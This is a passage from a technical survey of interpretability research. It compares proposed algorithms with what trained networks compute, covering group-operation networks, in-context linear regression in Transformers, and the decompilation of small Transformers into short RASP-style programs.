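| None | 99.99% | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$ |

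The coset account predicts all of these results. For example, with the absolute value, a neuron is zero only when the positions match. Stander and colleagues considered this result especially hard to explain with matrices, but He and colleagues found that modular-addition networks also keep perfect accuracy with the absolute value, so the property isn't specific to permutations.

Stander and colleagues' better evidence is the concentration on cosets, which the matrix account doesn't predict. A network that makes mistakes can provide a more direct test. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studied networks that track a running product of even permutations of five objects. After different permutations from the same coset, the networks gave the same outputs for identical further inputs at least 99.5% of the time, compared with at most 1.2% for permutations from different cosets. A network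 that tracked the full permutation would have distinguished permutations within a coset.

### A combined account and its accuracy bounds

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, by Wu and colleagues, combines the two accounts. In the triangle example, every matrix $\rho(g)$ moves corners to corners. If $v$ is a corner and $u$ is a fixed direction, $u \cdot \rho(g)v$ is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also depends only on which corner $v$ moves to, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that any function with both properties has this form.

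For the standard representation of $S_5$, the corners are five evenly spaced vectors $v_1, \dots, v_5$ in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors, and together they compute

$$f(c) = -\sum_{i,j} (v_i \cdot M v_j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[u\cdot(v_i - v_j)], \qquad M = \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1}).$$

The matrix $M$ leaves everything in place exactly when $c = ab$. If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of two different ones is $-\tfrac14$, and the right answer's lead over any other answer $c$ works out as

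$$f(ab) - f(c) = \tfrac{5}{4}\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}[u\cdot(Mv_j - v_j)].$$

The lead can't be negative, and for a typical direction $u$ it is zero only if $c$ is the right answer. Its average over all directions is proportional to the number of vectors that $M$ moves, which the trace measures. For a single direction, the lead also depends on which vectors move. This might account for some of the 15% of variance that the traces left unexplained.

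The combined account also explains why networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than another representation that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors for this other representation has 10 members, so it needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard one.

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the accounts into proofs of accuracy for 100 networks, using the method Gross and colleagues had applied to maximum-finding. They built an idealized network that follows the account exactly and proved a limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from it. Because the combined account treats all input pairs alike, they could find the idealized network's margin by running it once.

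| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Matrices | no useful bound | |
| Cosets | 0% | |
| Combined account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Combined account, the 55 networks without a known deviation from it | 91.7% | |

Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for the matrix account and state only that neither earlier explanation yielded a useful bound. The matrix account doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices, so a proof has no shortcut for that step. The coset account doesn't specify which values a neuron should assign to the cosets or its exact output weights. A proof has to assume the worst case for both, and the possible error then exceeds the idealized network's margin.

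A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also doubt that the interventions are evidence for the account, because the same tests gave similar results on a network for which it can't be right.

The 91.7% figure is somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues excluded networks after inspecting them for deviations. The averages imply that the bounds for the other 45 were close to zero. In some of those networks the direction $u$ differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the 25 pairs were missing. Yet all 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams had reported: each neuron was built from a single representation and was nearly constant on cosets. A network can therefore have both properties even when nobody can yet explain how its neurons work together.

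## Transformers that fit linear regressions from examples

A Transformer trained on many small regression problems can infer a linear rule from a few input-output pairs and predict the output for a new input. It does this without changing its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Researchers have proposed several textbook algorithms as proxies for what the network computes. Most fit its predictions closely, because they all give nearly the same answers on ordinary problems. Better evidence for choosing among them comes from networks too small to solve the task well, and from comparing how fast the network and the algorithms approach the answer.

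### The task and the candidate algorithms

Each problem has a hidden weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries, usually drawn from a normal distribution centred at zero. The network reads $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_N, y_N$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, then a query $x_q$, and has to predict $w \cdot x_q$. Every training problem has a new $w$, so the network can't memorize the rule.

Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples. If several fit equally well, it takes the shortest vector. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

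$$\hat{w} = (S + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad S = X^\top X$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution approaches least squares.

Gradient descent starts from $w = 0$ and repeatedly reduces the error by a small step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

The iterative form of Newton's method builds up an approximation $M$ to the inverse of $S$ and predicts with $\hat{w} = M X^\top y$:

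$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

In the first step from $w = 0$, gradient descent sets $w$ to $\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i x_i$, so its prediction for the query is

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

This is the output of an attention head without the softmax, with the $x_i$ as keys, $x_q$ as the query, the $y_i$ as values and an output matrix that multiplies by $\eta/N$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights that do this when each token contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The same layer also subtracts the current prediction from each $y_i$. A second layer then works on the remaining errors, which amounts to a second step of gradient descent.

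Suppose the true weights are $w = (2, 1)$, the examples are $(1,0) \to 2$ and $(1,1) \to 3$, and the query is $(1,2)$, whose correct answer is 4. With $\eta = 1$, one step of gradient descent from zero gives the weights $\tfrac12[2(1,0) + 3(1,1)] = (2.5, 1.5)$ and predicts 5.5. The attention layer computes the dot products of the query with the two examples, which are 1 and 3, and outputs $\tfrac12(1 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 3) = 5.5$. The errors left on the examples are $-0.5$ and $-1$, so the second layer adds $\tfrac12(-0.5 - 3) = -1.75$. The new prediction is 3.75, the same as after two steps of gradient descent.

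If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are separate tokens, the network first has to combine them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, and its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. This suggests that the first layer copies each $y_i$ next to its $x_i$, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head.

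### What a single trained layer learns

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the best learning rate, on 10,000 new problems. One metric measured the difference between the two predictions. The others compared sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query. For a linear predictor, the sensitivity is the weight vector it has inferred. The trained layer and gradient descent agreed almost perfectly on all the metrics. After correction for one scale factor, the trained weight matrices also matched the construction, and averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged.

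This match is informative because one step of gradient descent solves the task poorly. With these settings, even the best learning rate leaves about half of the variance in the answers unexplained, so the outputs of the network and the proxy don't match merely because both are correct. However, a single linear-attention layer has few alternatives to a gradient step, and Mahankali and others have proved that one such step is an optimal solution for this kind of layer.

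Von Oswald and colleagues also enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, and the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. For a single layer, this agreement adds little evidence. A linear-attention layer multiplies three token vectors together, so doubling every $x$ and $y$ multiplies its output by eight, whatever its weights are. If two such layers agree at one scale, they must therefore agree at every other, with any difference between their outputs scaled by the same factor. A more informative result is that the losses also stayed close on normal, exponential and Laplace-distributed inputs, which the layer had not been trained on.

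Networks with several layers did better than the same number of gradient steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues had to add a correction that they call GD++, which also changes the inputs in each layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_j$$

GD++ shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that a single learning rate suits them all better. With $\eta$ and $\gamma$ tuned separately for each layer, it matched a five-layer network almost perfectly, although the match got worse far outside the training range. The trained and constructed weights could no longer be averaged without raising the loss, so the evidence that the five-layer network implements GD++ comes mainly from its behaviour.

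The match was also weaker in more realistic architectures. A single softmax head could not reach the loss of one gradient step. Adding a second head closed much of the gap because the two heads partly cancelled the distortion from the softmax. Layer normalization also weakened the match.

### Why deep networks match least squares

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied standard Transformers with up to 16 layers. They measured the squared prediction difference between the network and each candidate algorithm:

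$$\mathrm{SPD}(A_1, A_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[(A_1(D)(x_q) - A_2(D)(x_q))^2\right]$$

Here $A(D)$ is the predictor that algorithm $A$ produces from the examples $D$. They also fitted a linear function to the network's answers to many queries that followed the same examples. This gave the weights implied by the network's predictions, which they compared with each algorithm's weights.

On problems with eight inputs and no noise, the 16-layer network matched least squares on both metrics, with a squared difference below 0.01 (scaled by dimension) for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent and one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates on one example at a time) matched the network clearly less well. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fitted the examples exactly, and the network used the shortest, as least squares does.

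With noise in the $y$ values, ridge regression fitted the network better, and the best-fitting $\lambda$ rose with the noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the entries of $w$ have variance $\tau^2$, the ridge predictor with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ has the lowest possible expected error. In every setting tested, this $\lambda$ also gave the closest match to the network.

These results are almost a restatement of the network's low loss. If $f^*$ is the best possible predictor, any other predictor $f$ satisfies

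$$\mathbb{E}[(f - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f^* - y)^2].$$

The first term on the right is the squared prediction difference between $f$ and $f^*$. In these experiments, $f^*$ is least squares when there is no noise and ridge regression when there is. A small difference therefore means the network is nearly optimal, whatever method it uses, just as any accurate bracket-matcher agrees with a stack program.

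Smaller networks are more revealing. On noiseless problems, a one-layer network matched one step of gradient descent best, though not closely. Networks with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares. Ridge regression isn't optimal without noise, so the match with it can't be a by-product of good performance. But the networks with two to four layers may have been running a few steps of gradient descent, which was not among the candidates. Stopping gradient descent early keeps the weights small, as ridge regression does.

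Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in the hidden vectors of a network trained on four-dimensional problems. They trained small auxiliary networks, called probes, to predict $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights from these vectors. The probes could recover $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. That order is consistent with an algorithm that first combines the examples and then solves for the weights, but it doesn't distinguish between methods of solving for them. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use the information it recovers.

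### Matching layers to steps of an algorithm

Algorithms can reach the same answer at different speeds. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer Transformer on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and trained a separate readout for each layer to get a prediction at every depth. For each layer, they found the number of steps at which an algorithm's errors had the highest cosine similarity to the network's.

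The speeds differ because Newton's method squares the remaining error. Along a direction in which $S$ has the value $s$, let $m$ be the current approximation to $1/s$ and $e = 1 - sm$ the remaining fraction of the error. After one iteration,

$$e' = 1 - s(2m - sm^2) = (1 - sm)^2 = e^2.$$

Gradient descent only reduces the error by a fixed factor at each step, so the number of steps it needs to match $k$ Newton iterations grows roughly like $2^k$.

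| Network layer | Newton: iterations, similarity | Gradient descent: steps, similarity | Conjugate gradient: steps, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 0.923 | 50, 0.831 | 2, 0.923 |
| 6 | 10, 0.954 | 50, 0.946 | 7, 0.957 |
| 7 | 14, 0.980 | 200, 0.974 | 12, 0.982 |
| 9 | 20, 0.993 | 900, 0.986 | 37, 0.994 |
| 12 | 21, 0.994 | 1,250, 0.987 | 36, 0.994 |

Each middle layer advances the network's solution by about as much as three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the layers grows exponentially with depth. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network uses a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the error into account. They don't claim that it runs Newton's method, since another second-order method, BFGS, also progressed at a similar rate to the layers.

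The similarity scores alone do not support this conclusion. Conjugate gradient, which Fu and colleagues reject because it converges too slowly, scores at least as well as Newton's method in every row. The gradient-descent scores for the early layers may also be too low, because the step counts tested jump from 1 to 50. When Fu and colleagues compared implied weights instead of errors, gradient descent matched the last layer slightly better than Newton's method did (0.978 vs. 0.974).

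Two predictors' errors can also have high cosine similarity when neither predictor has learned anything. The errors of the first layer have a similarity of 0.920 to those of one Newton iteration, but the implied weights have a similarity of 0.000. A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of $-y$ on every query, so two predictors with outputs near zero make nearly the same errors.

Fu and colleagues prove that a Transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers, if it uses ReLU in place of softmax and lets every position attend to every other. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention can do one iteration of the matrix inversion in two layers. Neither construction explains how the trained network matches so many iterations in so few layers. With 12 layers, the first construction would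 complete four iterations, while the last layer of the trained network matches 21 iterations.

Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than the names of the algorithms suggest. After $k$ steps, plain gradient descent can only produce powers of $S$ up to about $k$. GD++ replaces $S$ with $(I - \gamma S)S(I - \gamma S)$ in each layer, so the highest power can triple with each layer. Newton's method roughly doubles it with each iteration. So GD++ is not the slow method that Fu and colleagues rule out, and they cite a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method.

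More recent work adds the closed-form solution as a candidate proxy. With one input variable, fitting the slope of a line through the origin means dividing $\sum x_i y_i$ by $\sum x_i^2$. Attention can multiply but not divide, and gradient descent avoids division by repeatedly multiplying and adding. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a trained linear-attention Transformer mainly learned to calculate the closed-form solution, not the steps of gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes the implementation as approximate, with layer normalization used for the division. A small change in the architecture may therefore be enough to change the best proxy.

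### Prompts that separate the algorithms

The table below gives the predictions of four algorithms on small problems with $w = (2, 1)$. Gradient descent takes 15 steps with $\eta = 1$, Newton's method runs for 15 iterations from $M = S/(2\lVert S \rVert^2)$, and ridge regression uses $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Examples and query | Correct answer | Least squares | Ridge | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
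| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 1; query (1, 1) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 0.1) → 0.1; query (1, 1) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.07 | 2.81 |
| (2, 0) → 4 and (0, 2) → 2; query (2, 2) | 6 | 6.00 | 5.99 | 12.00 | 6.00 |
| (1, 0) → 2; query (1, 1) | 3 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On the first prompt, a small squared prediction difference would hardly distinguish the four. The second prompt is ill-conditioned, meaning its inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. The examples contain only a weak signal about the second weight, which gradient descent has barely begun to learn after 15 steps. On the third prompt, the inputs are twice as large, so the fixed learning rate is too high and gradient descent oscillates between 0 and twice the correct answer.

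When a prompt has too few examples to determine the weights, least squares, Newton's method and gradient descent from zero all give the shortest weight vector that fits the examples once they have converged. Such a prompt can't distinguish these methods from each other, but it can distinguish them from methods that choose a different solution, such as one with few nonzero weights. Prompts with about as many examples as inputs can also help distinguish between methods. On those prompts, Fu and colleagues found that the network became less similar to least squares but not to Newton's method, probably because exact least squares is unusually error-prone at that point.

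Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment on ill-conditioned data, where the variance was 100 times larger in half of the directions than in the others. The directions changed from problem to problem, so the network could not learn one fixed correction. Newton's method still matched the network after about 21 iterations, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. A 12-layer network can't run that many steps, which rules out plain gradient descent as its algorithm, but not GD++ or other variants that correct for curvature.

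Changing the scale of the inputs can also reveal differences between a Transformer and its proxy. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, networks with layer normalization did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training, so a proxy with a fixed learning rate would have underestimated their performance.

### Whether the results apply to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these experiments provide little evidence about language models. The regression networks train only on sequences of examples from the same family of tasks used to test them, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and develops the ability to learn from examples as a by-product. Showing that some weights implement gradient descent doesn't show that training on text produces those weights.

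They also argue that the weights in the construction look nothing like those of a real model. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak because the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. A network that stored $x$ and $y$ in rotated directions of the residual stream could do the same calculation with dense matrices.

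Order sensitivity is better evidence. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues put eight examples from a news-classification task into LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders, the output probabilities changed considerably. Order had a smaller effect when they fine-tuned the model on the same examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, whose results can depend on order.

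They then compared prompting with fine-tuning on four language tasks. The ten most likely tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and 512 examples gave 69%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. This suggests that the prompted model identifies a task it has already learned instead of learning it from scratch.

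The comparison refutes the idea that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a language model contains a small internal model and trains only that. Shen and colleagues tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search everywhere else an internal model might be. They also concede that the hypothesis they tested, which covers every pretrained model and every well-defined task, may be too strong. Von Oswald and colleagues had claimed less; they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and they presented gradient descent as possibly one of many mechanisms.

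### Mixtures of algorithms

If the best proxy changes with depth, noise and architecture, a single algorithm may be the wrong kind of proxy. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted mixture of four algorithms. It studies a two-layer Transformer on sequences from Markov chains rather than regression. Each chain has ten symbols, and the probability of each symbol in a sequence depends only on the one before it. The training data come from between 4 and 2,048 different chains.

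The four algorithms differ in what they count and how they use the counts. Each counts either single symbols in the prompt or pairs of neighbouring symbols, then uses the counts to work out which training chains the sequence resembles (retrieval) or to estimate a new chain directly (inference). With only two possible symbols and the prompt "A B A B A", inference from single symbols gives B a probability of 2/5 of coming next. Inference from pairs gives 3/4, because B followed A both times and the formula adds one imaginary observation of each possible pair.

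The proxy averages the predictions $p_a$ of the four algorithms:

$$p_{\text{network}} \approx \sum_{a=1}^{4} \omega_a\, p_a$$

With suitable weights $\omega_a$, the KL divergence between the mixture and the network was close to zero. The weights depended on the number of training chains, the length of the prompt and the amount of training. When trained on few chains, the network did well on those and badly on new ones, as retrieval would. Above 64 chains, this gap almost disappeared. With 128 chains, performance on new chains improved suddenly after about 600 training steps and later got worse, but performance on familiar chains didn't. Park and colleagues attribute this to a return from inference to retrieval.

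Regression networks may switch in a similar way. Park and colleagues compare their result with work by Raventós and others, who trained regression networks on different numbers of weight vectors. Networks trained on few vectors behaved as if they were averaging over those vectors, while networks trained on many could fit new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the training distribution shapes the algorithm a network learns.

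A close fit by a mixture of algorithms is weaker evidence about the mechanism than a close fit by one fixed algorithm, because the mixture can adjust its weights to each condition. The weights may also be poorly determined. After a long prompt from a familiar chain, retrieval from pairs and inference from pairs give nearly the same prediction, so many different weightings fit equally well. The two methods can be told apart on new chains, where their predictions differ.

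Park and colleagues also test which evidence a network uses by shuffling the prompt. This preserves the counts of single symbols but destroys the information in the pairs, so a network that relies on pairs should become much less accurate, and one that counts single symbols should not. Unlike the fitted weights, this test can contradict the account. But it shows only which information the network uses, and a network could produce mixed predictions without running four separate algorithms.

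## Transformers translated into short programs

In most of the cases so far, researchers thought of an algorithm first and then checked how well it fitted the network. Huang and colleagues started with trained Transformers instead and rewrote them as exact but usually enormous programs. They then deleted and simplified lines as long as each program still gave the same answers as its network. This produced short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network had learned to handle inputs much longer than those in training, but failed on the three tasks where no network did. How much such a program explains about its network depends on how closely it is tied to the original weights.

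### RASP and its dialect D-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced the programming language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021. A RASP variable has a value at every position of the sequence, and programs combine variables with three main operations:

- `select` compares a query at each position with keys at other positions and determines which positions to read from.
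- `aggregate` averages a variable over the selected positions.
- An element-wise function transforms the values at each position separately.

The first two correspond to an attention head and the third to an MLP.

RASP became important in research on length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and others conjectured that if a short RASP program solves a task, a Transformer trained on short inputs will solve it on longer ones. Experiments supported the conjecture but didn't show that the trained networks run such programs.

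To find out, Huang and colleagues designed a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which represent the token and the position as lists of zeros with a single one. A `select` line computes a score for each pair of positions,

$$\alpha(i,j) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(j),$$

where $v_q$ and $v_k$ are any two variables and the table $A$ is part of the program. An `aggregate` line adds up the scores from one or more `select` lines, applies a softmax and averages a variable with the resulting weights. Most other dialects have no softmax, so they can't reproduce a Transformer's attention exactly. A fourth operation, `project`, converts a variable into logits.

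### From weights to a program

The exact translation is possible only if layer normalization can be made linear. Layer normalization divides each vector by its standard deviation, which varies between inputs. Huang and colleagues replace this divisor with a fitted constant. If this hardly changes the network's answers, they can treat everything outside the softmax and the MLPs as linear and split the residual stream into separate terms.

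In the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and $E$ and $P$ contain the embeddings. With $Q$ and $K$ for the query and key matrices, the attention score is

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\, (E t_j + P p_j),$$

which multiplies out into four terms. One of them is $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j$. The product in brackets is a table with one row and one column per token, much like the table of attention scores in the maximum-finding network. Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line.

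Later layers work the same way but have more variables to combine, because every route through the network gets its own variable. With four heads, each variable can pass through any of the heads or bypass them all, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number. A network with four such layers goes from 2 variables to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer, each head needs a `select` line for every ordered pair of the 2,000 incoming variables, so the four heads need 16 million lines. The full translation has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with four heads.

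To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network a gate that can replace its value with a learned constant. They train the gates to replace as many values as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the original network's outputs low. Each constant is the same at every position, so the pruned program works for inputs of any length the network can process. They prune whole components first, then individual routes, and finally pairs of variables in the attention scores, which lets them shorten the program without writing out all 16 million lines.

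The last step replaces the remaining tables and functions with primitives, which are ready-made tables and functions from a small library. One primitive table has 1s on the diagonal, so it matches equal tokens. Another has the 1s shifted one place off the diagonal, so it matches each position with the one before it. If no primitive fits a table, the researchers train its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. If no primitive fits an MLP, they keep it as a learned function and inspect what it does to sample inputs.

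### Counting letters and copying a list

One task is to name the most frequent letter in a string. The one-layer network's 56 lines shrank to three, which amount to the following:

1. Average `token` over all positions so far, with equal weights.
2. Multiply the result by 10,000 to get the logits, ignoring the markers for the start and end of the string.
3. Apply a softmax.

For the string "b a b", the network's input is five tokens, including the two markers. The average is 0.4 for "b", 0.2 for "a" and 0.2 for each marker. The logits are 4,000 for "b" and 2,000 for "a", so the program outputs "b". The translation of the four-layer network shrank from 16 million lines to an equivalent three-line program.

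The factor of 10,000 comes from the library, which scales all its tables this way to make softmax nearly all-or-nothing. Even in a string of 150 letters, a one-letter lead produces a gap of about 66 logits, so the program gives its top answer almost all the probability. The original network may give its top answer less, but match accuracy (the same-prediction rate over whole inputs) compares only the top answers.

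A second program copies a list of distinct numbers. It uses the induction-head mechanism from the code-completion models, which was recovered automatically here. The program labels each position with the token before it, then outputs the token at the position whose label equals the current token. For the list 7, 3, 5, it works as follows after it reads the separator at the end.

| Current token | Matching position | Output |
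|---|---|---|
| separator | the 7, which follows the start marker | 7 |
| 7 | the 3, which follows a 7 | 3 |
| 3 | the 5, which follows a 3 | 5 |
| 5 | the separator, which follows a 5 | end |

The first row uses a special rule that matches the separator with positions labelled "start". In the last row, the program retrieves the separator but ignores it because it is a marker. All the numbers then have a logit of zero, so a small constant in favour of the end marker makes it the output.

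The program can't copy 7, 3, 7, 5, because after the first 7 the 3 and the 5 match equally well. For lists where single tokens repeat but neighbouring pairs don't, Huang and colleagues extracted longer programs that match two tokens at a time.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small networks with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They counted a network as length-generalizing if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. They ran the decompilation on inputs of all lengths up to 150 and called it successful if a program matched the network on at least 90% of those inputs.

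| Tasks | Generalized | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting from one number to another and several kinds of copying. The three failures were binary addition, deciding whether the number of ones in a string is even, and copying strings in which two symbols repeat freely. For the formal languages, the network has to predict at every position which symbols may come next.

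These figures describe the network that generalized best on each task. Huang and colleagues selected it after training networks with all 108 combinations of five settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. In a separate experiment, they fixed the settings for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained ten networks from different random seeds.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
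|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit, three strings interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other. The link between generalizing and having a short program is still strong, but it is less exact than the table of best networks suggests.

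### What a 90% match leaves open

The 90% threshold is strict for long answers but much looser for one-token answers, where a program could pass while disagreeing with the network on a tenth of its answers. However, the programs for one such task, naming the most frequent letter, match the network on at least 99% of inputs.

A larger problem, as with the stack program for brackets, is that the decompiled networks nearly always give the correct answer, so any correct program for the task would match them closely. A person could have written the three-line letter counter without looking at the weights, and it would have scored just as well.

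The better evidence comes from how the program was obtained. Pruning keeps some parts of the original network, with their original weights, and replaces everything else with fitted constants. If the answers stay the same, the remaining parts are enough to produce them. Most of the program's lines also correspond to a specific head or MLP, which researchers can examine directly.

The last step, simplifying the remaining tables, weakens the link between the program and the network. Huang and colleagues train these tables on the task rather than on the network's answers, and only check that match accuracy stays high enough. The program can therefore shift towards the correct answers instead of the network's. For brackets nested up to 12 deep, the program solved 92% of inputs after pruning and 100% after simplification, while its match with the network rose from 92% to 99%. The pruned version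 is worse at the task but closer to the original weights, so it may better describe how the network works.

Simplification can also reduce the match. The match fell from 94% to 86% for the program from one of the counting networks, and from 92% to 80% for one of the programs for the interleaved strings. Both programs count as successes because they passed the threshold before simplification, so the printed versions are less faithful than the criterion implies. For both tasks, though, a network with another architecture gave a program that stayed above 90%.

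Many operations in the final programs are not primitives. Primitives from the library replaced 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the MLPs, and a person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs. The sorting program, for instance, uses a learned table that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, followed by a learned function that picks the strongest candidate.

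The program for one type of bracket nested up to four deep is a clearer case. Its first line averages `token`, which gives the share of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. A learned function then determines which symbols may come next. From sample inputs, Huang and colleagues inferred these rules:

- An opening bracket may follow if the openings exceed the closings by less than four times the number of start markers.
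- A closing bracket may follow if there are more openings than closings.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

There is always exactly one start marker, so its share can serve as a unit. If the start marker, openings and closings have shares of 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4, the openings lead the closings by 1/4, which is one unit, so the depth is 1. The handwritten bracket algorithm also derives depth from an average. The rules fit the samples, but they are an interpretation of the learned function and don't prove what it does on every input.

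The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much each line contains. One nine-line program for copying lists without repeated pairs combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. With 16 ordinary tokens, that variable has at least 4,096 entries, and a `select` line that compares it with itself needs a table of more than 16 million numbers. A person can describe the table's regular pattern in a sentence, but the program is simple only if that description is right.

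### When decompilation fails

If decompilation fails, the network may not implement a simple algorithm, or the method may have missed it. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for networks that don't generalize, arguing that one should not expect such networks to contain a short program. They regard the failures as a finding about Transformers rather than a defect of the method.

One alternative explanation is that networks that fail on long inputs may behave too erratically there for a short program to match. To test this, the researchers took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but generalized poorly to longer ones, and decompiled them using only the short inputs. This worked for three networks. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalization was made linear.

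Half of these failures were due to the long inputs. The other half may reflect either a complicated mechanism or a simple one that depends on layer normalization. Almost every failure in the study occurred at the step that makes layer normalization linear, so "not decompilable" mostly means that this step changed the network's answers.

A simple algorithm can need real layer normalization. The handwritten bracket algorithm, which fits on a page, uses layer normalization to cancel a division by the position. A fixed constant can't do this at every position, so a network that ran the algorithm exactly would probably fail the test.

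Some of the networks trained on formal languages probably use simple methods that the translation can't express. Five networks could not be decompiled even though they generalized, with 100% accuracy at every length tested. One that may well use such a method has a single layer and a single head, and handles brackets nested up to three deep. Decompilation succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, and it is hard to see why a depth of 3 should require a fundamentally more complicated algorithm.

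Another of the five may really have no program. Its language consists of strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which only 2s follow the last 0. Theoretical work had shown that C-RASP, the dialect most closely linked to length generalization, can't express this language. Huang and colleagues suggest the network scored so well because the test strings weren't designed to be difficult.

They also pruned the failed networks with layer normalization intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections, which supports the view that these networks are more entangled than the others. But this test covered only the coarsest of the three pruning stages, which removes connections between whole components. A network that is dense at that level could still follow a regular pattern that gates cannot isolate.

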